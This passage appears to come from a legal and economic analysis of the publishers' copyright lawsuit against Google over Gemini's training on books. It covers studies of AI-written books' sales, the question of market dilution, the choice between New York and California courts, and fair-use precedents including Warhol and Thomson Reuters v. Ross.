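Most AI-written books have few readers. Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of customer ratings as a proxy for sales, after checking that the two rise and fall together. Books with AI text received about 61% fewer ratings than other books of the same category and age. They cost $7.93 on average, compared with $16.53 for other books.

The economists attribute most of the gap to differences in who uses AI. Inexperienced authors, and those whose earlier books had done poorly, were more likely to adopt it. When the economists compared books by the same author, just over a third of the gap remained. The gap also narrowed considerably between 2023 and 2025.

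Sales figures are available for one part of the market. In *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 14,419 genre novels, nearly all self-published, that went on sale on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026. The team includes all three researchers from the experiment with famous authors. They obtained the full text of every novel, ran it through the AI-text detector Pangram and matched each book to its daily sales.

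A book counted as having substantial AI text if Pangram flagged more than a quarter of it. Such books made up 20% of the sample but only 12% of copies sold around their launch. Their share of all sales in the sample rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% in the second quarter of 2026. The most successful of these books earned $643,000 in a year from 80,431 copies, and eight titles under one author name brought in $1.7 million.

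These sales are not trivial, but they include books in which only a quarter of the text is AI-written. Some of the 80,431 buyers may therefore have paid mainly for a human author's plot and prose. Raising the cutoff to half the text reduces the books' share of launch sales from 12% to 8%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues studied only fiction and left out titles with virtually no sales, which probably explains why they found AI text in a much smaller share of books than the 60% that Reimers and Waldfogel found. The 60% figure comes from a sample of Amazon books that also included non-fiction and books that hardly anyone bought.

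Krass's *AI-Assisted Writing* describes Bill Johns, who has put 445 books on sale, all written by ChatGPT. Some of the books have never sold a copy. Coral Hart used chatbots to publish 200 romances under 21 pen names in a year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of about 250 per book. Few novelists could live on sales of 250 copies per book, since few can publish 200 books a year.

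Buyers were not told whether any of the novels in the Amazon sample contained AI text, so the sales do not show that people would knowingly choose an AI-written novel. This may matter little in court, since an author loses the sale whether or not the buyer knows what they bought, but it does matter for predicting what would happen if Amazon labelled the books.

Readers may benefit as well, and a court may weigh public benefits under the fourth factor. Economists measure this benefit as consumer surplus, the value people get from their purchases beyond the price they pay. Estimates of the gain have changed so much that none is a firm basis for Google's argument. In the January 2026 version of their paper, Reimers and Waldfogel calculated that AI could eventually raise the consumer surplus from books by a quarter to a half. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026)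 gives about 5% for the increase in releases up to 2025, and about 10% if releases stay at three times their old level. Reimers and Waldfogel's May revision puts the gain at 7% in 2025. A later revision, *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (2026), describes it as only modest.

### Do human authors sell less as a result?

The two main studies measure different things, so both may be right even though their findings seem to conflict. Reimers and Waldfogel conclude that AI "has not displaced authors active prior to LLMs", while Chakrabarty and colleagues report that human-written novels now earn less.

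To study how many books authors publish, the economists Reimers and Waldfogel collected every ebook released since 2008 in eight narrow categories, including fantasy, world history and mysteries with female detectives. The total was nearly 480,000. Authors who had published before chatbots arrived released more books after 2023. According to the latest revision of the economists' paper, these authors' output of books without AI text remained stable.

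The finding does not show that established authors' incomes held up. A novelist who earns half as much from each book may write twice as many. Google can still use the finding, because Judge Chhabria's concern in *Kadrey* was that authors would have less reason to write, and so far established authors are still writing. The publishers can answer that many of the books released in 2024 and 2025 were under way before the number of AI-written books peaked.

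Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the number of novels in their sample that sold at least one copy in a quarter grew 19-fold between the first quarters of 2023 and 2026. Quarterly revenue grew ninefold, so the average revenue per novel sold fell.

Those figures are less alarming than they sound. The sample contains only books published since January 2023, so the count starts near zero. If authors had released the same number of novels every quarter, the total would still have grown 13-fold by early 2026. Because novels tend to sell best when they are new, revenue would have grown more slowly than the number of titles even without chatbots.

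The researchers' fairer comparison counts only revenue from each book's advance orders and first 90 days on sale. By this measure, revenue per book fell between the 2023 and 2025 releases in six of eight genres, and in seven of eight among novels with no AI text. This is the best evidence so far that human authors are losing money, because it rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that poorly selling AI books dragged down the average.

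The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror novels, where revenue per human-written book rose by 35%. AI text appeared later and less often in these genres than in the others. The researchers take this as a sign that AI caused the decline elsewhere, since a general slump would presumably have hit fantasy too. The inference is reasonable, but it relies heavily on one group of genres, where revenue may have risen for reasons unrelated to AI.

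Other details fit displacement less well. Revenue per book rose in 2024, for human-written and AI-assisted novels alike, before it fell in 2025. If AI-written books displace human ones, it is unclear why they did no visible damage in 2024, when they were already multiplying.

The 2023 and 2025 releases also come from different authors. If successful novelists began using AI, their books would leave the human-written group, and that group's average would fall even if no author had lost readers. Reimers and Waldfogel found that weaker authors were the most likely to adopt AI, which partly answers this objection because losing them should have raised the average. But they also found that better authors were using AI by 2025.

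The researchers also report that novels with no AI text held about 88% of the top 25 sales places where AI-heavy books were rarest, compared with about 63% where AI-heavy books were most common. Some of this drop reflects the larger share of AI-heavy books on sale, because a group with more books will usually fill more of the top places. The rankings also cover only the sampled novels, so a book in the "top 25" may rank far lower on Amazon's own chart.

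Chakrabarty and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons are "associational", which is the main limitation. They show that revenue fell as AI books spread, but not that AI books caused the fall. The sales data also came from an unnamed "Big Five" American trade publisher, a group that includes Hachette. That does not make the figures wrong, but Google would want to check them, and the publisher supplied them under an agreement that forbids their public release.

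The causal evidence is stronger for pictures than for books. Reimers and Waldfogel cite research showing that generative AI brought new sellers and more variety to a large stock image marketplace but sharply reduced the output of images made without AI. Another study they cite found a similar drop among artists who draw in the style of Japanese comics. AI may affect novels in the same way, but an AI picture takes only seconds to make, and stock image buyers seldom care who made it.

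The authors in these studies also differ from the plaintiffs. The evidence of falling revenue concerns self-published novelists, not textbooks, journals or Turow's hardbacks. Reimers and Waldfogel note that self-published authors often have neither an ISBN nor a copyright registration. Many of the authors with the best evidence of harm would therefore fall outside the proposed class.

### How much of the loss comes from copying?

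Even if the publishers proved a loss, Chhabria would count against Google only the extra sales lost because of the copying. Suppose readers would buy a million human-written mysteries a year if language models did not exist. This figure and the others in the table are invented.

| What developers have built | Human-written mysteries sold | Sales lost to AI |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 1,000,000 | 0 |
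| A model trained only on licensed and public-domain text | 920,000 | 80,000 |
| The actual model, trained on copied books as well | 850,000 | 150,000 |

The authors lose 150,000 sales to AI, but they would have lost 80,000 of those even to a model that copied nothing without permission, so the copying caused the loss of only the other 70,000. A court that blamed Google for all 150,000 would also be penalising it for creating a competitor to authors, which is lawful.

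Chhabria did not mention licensed books when he set out this comparison in *Kadrey*, and including them could change the answer a great deal.

If the developer had bought licences for 50,000 recent mysteries, its lawful model might have written almost as well as the actual one, and authors might have sold 855,000 books instead of 920,000. The copying would then account for only 5,000 lost sales. The more convincingly the publishers argue that Google could have licensed good books, the better the lawful model would have been and the smaller the loss from copying. They would reply that Google would then have paid them for the licences, but neither Chhabria nor Alsup counted lost licence fees as market harm.

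The publishers also need the comparison to leave out all unlicensed books, not only their own, because removing 17 sample titles would hardly change the mysteries Gemini writes.

None of the market studies can fill in the middle row of the table. Researchers can compare sales before and after chatbots, or genres with more and less AI text. But every leading model on the market was trained on text that included copyrighted books, so at best such a study would find the 150,000.

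It would also not show how much of the effect was due to Gemini. In a 2025 survey that Reimers and Waldfogel cite, 45% of 1,229 authors used AI to help with their work, and 85% of those used ChatGPT.

Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for traces of existing books in the novels that sold well. They searched for phrases of five or more words that appear in no more than five volumes on Google Books and nowhere in a large snapshot of the web. One example is "The question circled his mind like a vulture". Such phrases covered 45% of the words in the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, compared with about 38% in the 50 top-earning novels with no AI text. Among the top-earning novels with substantial AI text, those that used more of these phrases earned more.

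The publishers could directly link the copying to lost sales by showing that models picked up such phrases from copied books and that the phrases helped to sell novels. The study does not establish this link, because it cannot trace a phrase to a particular book, let alone to one that Google copied. Human bestsellers are also full of these phrases, and prize-winning fiction has about half as many, so the measure may mostly reflect the conventions of popular fiction.

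The publishers' most useful evidence is still Google's own finding about models trained only on public-domain books. According to documents quoted by Hachette Book Group and its co-plaintiffs, Google's AI teams chose copyrighted books because doing without them had "a big impact" on performance. The quotations give no scores, so they can't be used to estimate how many human-written mystery novels are displaced. But they describe the case in the middle row of the table, which no outside researcher has been able to observe.

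They also suggest that Google has already built something close to the model the publishers need for comparison. If Google still has a version trained without copyrighted books, the publishers could request access to it during discovery. They could then give that version and the one trained on copyrighted books the same prompts for mysteries, and have readers choose between the results in a blind test. If readers clearly preferred the mysteries from the model trained on copyrighted books, that would show that the copying made Gemini a stronger competitor. An economist would still have to estimate how many sales that advantage took from human authors.

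## Which court will decide, and which precedents matter there?

The publishers can demand Google's internal models and data only once their case gets under way, and nobody yet knows which court will hear it. Google wants to move the case from New York to the Northern District of California, where a group of writers and illustrators has been suing the company over its AI models since July 2023.

The choice of court affects both the schedule and which precedents bind the judge. A trial judge in New York must follow the Second Circuit, and one in California must follow the Ninth. If a New York judge transfers a copyright case to California, the judge there generally applies the Ninth Circuit's reading of the Copyright Act. Second Circuit rulings such as *Google Books* would then be persuasive but not binding.

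### From California to New York

The writers and illustrators asked Judge Eumi Lee in October 2025 to certify their classes, and on 15 January 2026 Hachette and Cengage asked to join the case, as Law360 reported. According to the Association of American Publishers, the original plaintiffs welcomed them and told the judge that a class without publishers "risks arguments unmade and necessary evidence missing".

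Google objected that the publishers had waited two and a half years and would disrupt the proceedings. It argued that if they wanted to present their own evidence, "they can file their own case" (Publishers Lunch, 2026).

Judge Lee heard the request on 20 February and was sceptical. The publishers' lawyer conceded that if she did not certify a class, "this probably isn't the lane for publishers". She replied that this sounded like "hedging your bets", according to the transcript quoted in Google's July filing (Google, 2026). She had still not ruled when Hachette and Cengage sued in New York on 10 July, together with Elsevier and Scott Turow. Hachette and Cengage then asked her for permission to withdraw their request.

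Judge Lee granted the request in August and refused to make Cengage and Hachette pay Google's legal costs. But *Judge Lee denies attorneys’ fee to Google after Cengage, Hachette withdraw motion*, from Chat GPT Is Eating the World, reports that she was unhappy they had sued "3,000 miles away", which she called "a tactic that will surely duplicate efforts and waste judicial and party resources".

Google told the publishers to file their own case, and they did, which puts it in a slightly awkward position. Google says it meant a suit on their own behalf, but they brought another class action that covers many of the same people. Google also uses the New York suit against the California plaintiffs, arguing that Judge Lee need not certify a class when copyright owners can sue individually. That argument works for large publishers but is much less convincing for a novelist whose book earns a few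 thousand dollars a year.

### Google's case for a transfer

Google wrote to Judge Loretta Preska on 4 August to ask for a transfer. It relies mainly on the first-filed rule, under which the court that received the earlier of two similar lawsuits normally hears both. The publishers can overcome this presumption by showing that New York is clearly more convenient or that special circumstances apply.

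The publishers replied that some of their claims fall outside the California class. These concern journal articles, books that Google copied but never used for training, American copyrights held by owners abroad, and the removal of copyright information. In his letter of 10 August, Google's lawyer Nikolaides answered that all these claims arise from the training of the same models, and that the rule still applies when the later suit is broader. He added that the engineers and the technical evidence are in California, where the parties have already spent more than 18 months gathering evidence.

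The publishers also pointed out that New York is the historic centre of American publishing, that Google has staff there who work on generative AI or licensing, and that the Google Books case was litigated there. Nikolaides replied that three of the five plaintiffs are based elsewhere. He added that Hachette and Cengage had tried to join the case in California despite the Google Books litigation in New York, and had told Judge Lee that a substantial part of the events took place in California.

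Google's contracts may give it a stronger argument. Google says its agreements with some of the plaintiffs require disputes to go to California courts. The Supreme Court held in 2013 that judges should enforce a valid agreement of this kind in nearly every case. If publishers supplied files to Google's book services under these agreements, the agreements would apply more clearly to Count I, which concerns those files, than to Count II, which concerns pages scraped from the web. Their effect depends on how broadly they define a dispute.

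Judge Preska heard argument on 8 October and reserved her decision, and no ruling had been reported by early December. A transfer to California seems more likely than not. The publishers tried to join the case there, which makes it hard for them to argue that California is unsuitable. Two suits against Meta also moved from New York to California in the weeks before the hearing, as PayAuthors notes. The authors in one of those suits agreed to the move after a judge had transferred the publishers' own suit against Meta, according to PayAuthors' *Joint letter* (2026).

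### What would happen to the case in California

The Northern District usually sends related cases to the judge who has the oldest one, so Judge Lee would probably receive this one too. She also has the music publishers' lawsuit against Anthropic over song lyrics, so she might already have ruled on market harm from a language model by the time she considered the book publishers' evidence.

The publishers would also have to deal with the existing class action. Judge Lee had heard argument on class certification but had not ruled by mid-October. If she certifies a class that includes their books, they could stay in it or opt out and continue alone, but they could hardly represent the same owners in a second class over the same copying. Elsevier would be less affected, because journal articles fall outside the California class.

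Seven textbook authors, including the finance professor Zvi Bodie, have also asked to join the California case and lead a separate group for textbooks. PayAuthors' *Both Google and the authors' and artists' lead counsel oppose textbook authors'* (2026) reports that the lawyers leading the case oppose any change in leadership and say textbook authors already belong to the proposed class for books. Google calls the request "too little, too late" and says the authors' points about textbooks support its view that ownership, licensing and damages need separate proof for every work. If Judge Lee accepts that view, she could reject the publishers' class for the same reason. She will hear the textbook authors' request on 6 January 2027.

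If the case stays in New York, the publishers would keep control of their own class action but start with less evidence than the California plaintiffs have. They have already quoted some of the Google documents that emerged in California.

### The Second Circuit on substitutes

A New York court would start with *Authors Guild v. Google*, the 2015 *Google Books* ruling. Judge Pierre Leval held that the fourth factor requires "a meaningful or significant effect" on the market. The near-verbatim passage from Mankiw's textbook therefore helps the publishers only if Gemini reproduces enough text to replace a significant number of sales.

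Leval paid close attention to how Google had limited the snippets. Google permanently hid one snippet on every page and one whole page in every ten. It showed no snippets from dictionaries, cookbooks or books of short poems, because a single snippet might be all that a reader of those books wanted. Google thus recognised years ago that a short extract can replace some kinds of book. Similarly, a student may need only one section of a textbook for the next day's class, and the publishers say that Gemini will provide the whole section.

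The ruling helps the publishers much less on imitations, because Leval treated facts about literary style as information that anyone may supply. They can reply that Google Books only reported facts about books and never used them to write a competing book.

The Second Circuit's 2024 ruling in *Hachette v. Internet Archive* is better for the publishers. The Internet Archive, a non-profit digital library, scanned print books and lent out the scans, normally no more copies at a time than it and its partner libraries held in print. Four publishers sued over 127 titles. Judge John Koeltl ruled for them in March 2023, as Publishers Weekly's *AAP Files Brief Opposing Internet Archive's Bid to Appeal Ruling* recounts, and the Second Circuit agreed.

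The Internet Archive's hired experts found no harm to sales, but the appeals court accepted the publishers' account of the harm even though they offered no sales study. The court could rely on common sense because the Archive's scans served the same purpose as the publishers' ebooks. It also decided that readers' enjoyment of free books did not outweigh the damage to authors' incentives, reasoning that the public would lose in the long run if fewer people wrote.

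That reasoning about incentives resembles Judge Chhabria's argument for market dilution. A New York judge could use it to answer Google's claim that Gemini's benefits to the public outweigh its harm to authors. But Chhabria refused to draw the same inference about machine-written books, because the Archive had supplied complete copies of the publishers' books.

For sequels and study guides, the most useful precedent may be *Castle Rock v. Carol Publishing* (1998). Carol had published a book of 643 trivia questions about the sitcom *Seinfeld*. The producers had shown little interest in publishing such a book, and nobody proved that the quiz had reduced the show's audience. The Second Circuit still found market harm, because a quiz book is the sort of derivative work that a programme's owner might develop or license, and the owner may also choose not to. Turow could make the same argument about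 a new Rusty Sabich novel, even one he never intended to write. The ruling would not help Becky Lomax, whose imitator borrowed none of her expression.

### Licence fees may depend most on the venue

*American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994) could help the publishers more than any of these rulings. A Texaco chemist photocopied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis* to keep in his files. The Second Circuit found only slight evidence that such copying reduced journal subscriptions. But companies could buy photocopying licences through a central agency, and the court counted the lost licence fees as market harm.

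Texaco objected that counting lost licence fees as harm was circular. The court responded by counting them only in markets that are "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". A working market for AI training licences might qualify, and Google already buys such licences. The facts of the case also suit Elsevier, which now owns the *Journal of Catalysis*.

A later Second Circuit case limits *Texaco*. In *Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley* (2006), a publisher reproduced without a licence small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in a history of the band. The court held that the use was transformative and that copyright owners cannot claim lost licence fees from a transformative market. A New York judge who found AI training as transformative as Alsup and Chhabria did would therefore probably disregard lost licence fees.

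A New York judge who found training only slightly transformative would have binding authority for counting lost licensing fees as market harm. Dilution would then matter less, because the publishers could show harm without proving that any reader chose a machine-written book.

### *Warhol* applies in either court

The Supreme Court's 2023 ruling in *Warhol v. Goldsmith* binds judges in both New York and California. In 1984 *Vanity Fair* paid Lynn Goldsmith $400 to use her photograph of Prince as the basis for one illustration. Andy Warhol made that illustration and 15 other works from the photograph. In 2016 Warhol's foundation licensed one of those 15 works to the magazine's parent company for $10,000 and paid Goldsmith nothing.

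The Court considered only the first factor and held that it favoured Goldsmith. Warhol had given the photograph a new look and arguably a new meaning, but the foundation was selling the result for the same purpose as the original, to illustrate a magazine story about Prince. The Court connected this factor to substitution because a copy that serves the same purpose as the original is more likely to replace it.

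*Warhol* also requires courts to judge each use separately. This helps the publishers most, because it supports their argument that the *Google Books* ruling does not cover training Gemini on the same scans.

The ruling is less relevant to imitation of style than it might seem. Warhol applied his own style to somebody else's photograph, and his style did not excuse the copying. A user who asks Gemini for a Lomax-style introduction is applying somebody else's style to a park that anyone may describe, and the result reproduces no photograph or passage of text. The publishers can still use *Warhol* against the copying during training if they persuade a judge that the purpose of that copying was to produce more travel guides.

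Google can answer that most people use Gemini for other things. Alsup and Chhabria both wrote after *Warhol*, and both found training highly transformative.

### What is different in the Ninth Circuit

Google would have one clear advantage in California. The Ninth Circuit has twice excused companies that copied a rival's software to make a competing product. The publishers would already have to distinguish *Sega v. Accolade*, and *Sony v. Connectix* (2000) is arguably worse for them. Connectix copied the PlayStation's built-in software many times while developing a program that let people play PlayStation games on a computer. The finished program contained none of Sony's code. Although the program could reduce Sony's console sales, the court called Connectix a legitimate competitor and ruled that its copying was fair use.

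A lawyer for Google could describe Gemini in almost the same terms, saying that Google copied books while building a product, that the product usually writes new text, and that some authors lose sales to it. The publishers would reply, as Chhabria did about *Sega*, that copying functional code is different from copying good writing. A California trial judge could accept that distinction but would still have to address *Connectix*, which is only persuasive authority in New York.

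The Ninth Circuit treats close imitations much as the Second Circuit does. In *Dr. Seuss Enterprises v. ComicMix* (2020), it rejected a fair-use defence for a book that put *Star Trek* characters into scenes copied from Dr. Seuss's *Oh, the Places You'll Go!* It held that the defendant had to prove there was no market harm, and that such harm included lost sales of derivative works. Turow's argument about the sequel should therefore be about as strong in either circuit.

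If the publishers later sued over Gemini's outputs, the Ninth Circuit's test for substantial similarity could help them a little. Judges there compare a list of elements that includes mood and pace, which are closer to style than plot or characters are. But they first disregard unprotected elements, so mood alone would not be enough.

Neither appeals court has ruled on market dilution, so the judge's own view may matter more than the venue.

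### How Ross used Westlaw

The Third Circuit was the first appeals court to rule on AI training and fair use. Its decision of 29 September 2026 in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* does not bind either of the courts that might hear the Google case, but judges in both will read it.

Each Westlaw headnote links to the passage of a judge's opinion that it summarises. Ross wanted its search engine to find such passages when a lawyer typed a question in ordinary English, so it needed thousands of examples of good and bad answers.

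A contractor wrote about 25,000 memos for this purpose, as Montgomery-Reeves explains in the court's opinion. Each contained a legal question and four to six passages from judges' opinions, labelled "great", "good", "topical" or "irrelevant". The drafters turned thousands of headnotes into questions. The passage they labelled "great" was most often the one that Westlaw's editors had linked to that headnote. Ross's software therefore learned from both the editors' wording and their judgement about which passage answers which question.

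The trial court found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, although its finished product showed lawyers only extracts from a database of about ten million judicial opinions.

### Purpose, competition and market harm in *Ross*

The Third Circuit called this "an ordinary copyright case". It held that the headnotes were original enough for protection and rejected Ross's fair-use defence, citing similar purpose and direct competition.

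The evidence of competition was unusually clear. Ross compared its service with Westlaw in advertisements and charged similar prices. Its executives hoped the service would replace Westlaw, and some law firms did switch. At the argument in June, Ross's side conceded that the two products were "at some level" the same to a user, according to Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence*.

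Judge Stephanos Bibas, whose 2025 ruling the Third Circuit upheld, found harm in two markets: legal research, where Ross meant to replace Westlaw, and a potential market for data to train legal AI tools. Thomson Reuters had used headnotes to train its own search tools, but Bibas said the effect on a potential market would be enough even if it had not. Four months later, Alsup and Chhabria refused to count lost licence fees from AI training. Bibas could count them because he had found that Ross's use was not transformative.

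The Third Circuit's April 2026 ruling in *ASTM v. UpCodes* also shows the importance of proving lost business. UpCodes had published, word for word, technical standards that governments had adopted into their building codes, and the court held that this was probably fair use. Sterne Kessler attributes the result to UpCodes' distinct purpose of telling people what the law is, and to ASTM's failure to prove that UpCodes had taken over its market. Ross's lawyer began his argument by asking the judges to reverse under this ruling, according to the transcript from the Third Circuit (2026).

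The same court thus approved a website that displayed complete copyrighted texts and, five months later, ruled against a product that displayed none. Purpose and competition explain these rulings much better than the amount of protected text that reaches users, which cannot account for the difference.

### Does *Ross* apply to Gemini?

Madigan, of the Copyright Alliance, which advocates for copyright owners, concludes that generative AI defendants should be worried. The best argument for this view is that Ross lost even though its users saw nothing that belonged to Thomson Reuters, so a developer cannot win just by showing that its outputs are lawful. The publishers could add that their case is stronger in one respect, because Google allegedly used novels to build a product that writes novels, whereas Ross used headnotes to build a search tool.

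Some supporters of fair use also criticize the decision. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the court did fair use a disservice and misapplied merger, the rule that copyright does not protect wording when an idea can be expressed in only a few ways. The merger criticism concerns headnotes, which often closely follow a judge's own language. It would not help Google with a thriller, because there are countless ways to write one.

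Google's better response is that Ross made one product to replace one rival. Lawyers used Ross for a task they had previously done on Westlaw, but very few people who ask Gemini to fix a spreadsheet would otherwise have bought a novel. The Third Circuit also noted that Ross's software was not generative. Bibas had warned that his decision covered only non-generative AI. Sag (2025), in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence (Summary Judgement)*, found this distinction unclear because Bibas never said why it should matter.

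One possible reason is that a generative model can produce new works that benefit the public, which a judge may weigh in its favour. But the same ability lets it compete with authors, so the distinction could help either side.

*Ross* supports narrow claims about particular products more than the broad claim about a flood of unrelated books. Elsevier's claim about journal publishers' own AI research tools is the closest match. The facts would closely resemble those in *Ross* if Elsevier can show that Google trained Gemini on its articles and that universities then replaced such a tool with Gemini. Cengage might make a similar argument about its study aids and Google's "Homework Help". Turow would find this harder, because Google sells no service that does specifically what his novels do.

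### Where a ruling on dilution may come first

Several judges in other cases could rule on market dilution before the court in the publishers' case does. The table lists the latest reported step in each case.

| Case | Judge | Latest reported step | Appeal goes to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers v. Google | Preska, New York | Transfer argued on 8 October | Second Circuit, or Ninth if moved |
| Writers and illustrators v. Google | Lee, California | Class certification argued, undecided in mid-October | Ninth Circuit |
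| Music publishers v. Anthropic | Lee, California | Argued in October | Ninth Circuit |
| Authors v. Databricks | Breyer, California | Hearing set for 18 December | Ninth Circuit |
| Authors and news publishers v. OpenAI | Stein, New York | Summary judgment motions pending in November | Second Circuit |
| Publishers v. Meta | Chhabria (expected), California | Ruled related to *Kadrey* on 22 October | Ninth Circuit |

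The music publishers' case may produce the earliest answer. In March, Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Summary judgment briefing gets pushed back in OpenAI MDL suit* (2026) called it the only case where a fair-use ruling could reasonably be expected in 2026. The hearing, then due in July, took place in October. Judge Lee has already shown some caution about market harm. In March 2025 she refused to order Anthropic to stop using the lyrics, partly because the music publishers claimed damage to a licensing market before anyone had decided whether training required a licence.

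Song lyrics may be a poor test of dilution. A lyric is short enough for a model to repeat in full, so Judge Lee could decide the case on direct substitution without addressing competition from new songs.

Judge Charles Breyer is hearing a lawsuit against Databricks that concerns books. He dismissed the authors' copyright claim once but let an amended version proceed in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors' AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). The authors may have trouble proving dilution because Databricks sells mainly to businesses, which rarely need novels. Breyer could accept the theory and still find no evidence that the company's models had reduced anyone's sales.

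The OpenAI cases have the fullest evidence about books, including records of what users asked ChatGPT to do. Chat GPT Is Eating the World reported in March that Judge Stein had moved the deadline for the last round of summary judgment briefs from 16 October to 6 November and had set no hearing date. His ruling would not bind Judge Preska, though they sit in the same court. A Second Circuit decision on appeal would bind her if she still had the case.

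In *The Open Questions in U.S. Generative AI Copyright Litigation*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb writes that the critical question in these cases is whether models promote new expression or replace existing works "by making accessible their protected expression". If judges ask the question that way, the dilution argument fails regardless of the evidence, because a generated seaside mystery that copies nothing doesn't make any author's protected expression accessible. The publishers need judges to ask instead whether copying the books made Gemini better at drawing away their readers.

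Chhabria already asks that question, and the same publishers may soon be able to answer it before him in the suit they filed against Meta in May 2026. According to PayAuthors, he has scheduled the first Meta trial for 3 May 2027, but the law professor Contreras (2026) notes that that trial concerns other issues in *Kadrey*. A ruling on the publishers' evidence of dilution would probably come later.

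The publishers accepted the move of their Meta case to California, where it went to the judge who devised their best theory. They are resisting a similar move for the Google case, which would probably go to Judge Lee. She has not endorsed any such theory and has already criticised how the publishers chose their court.
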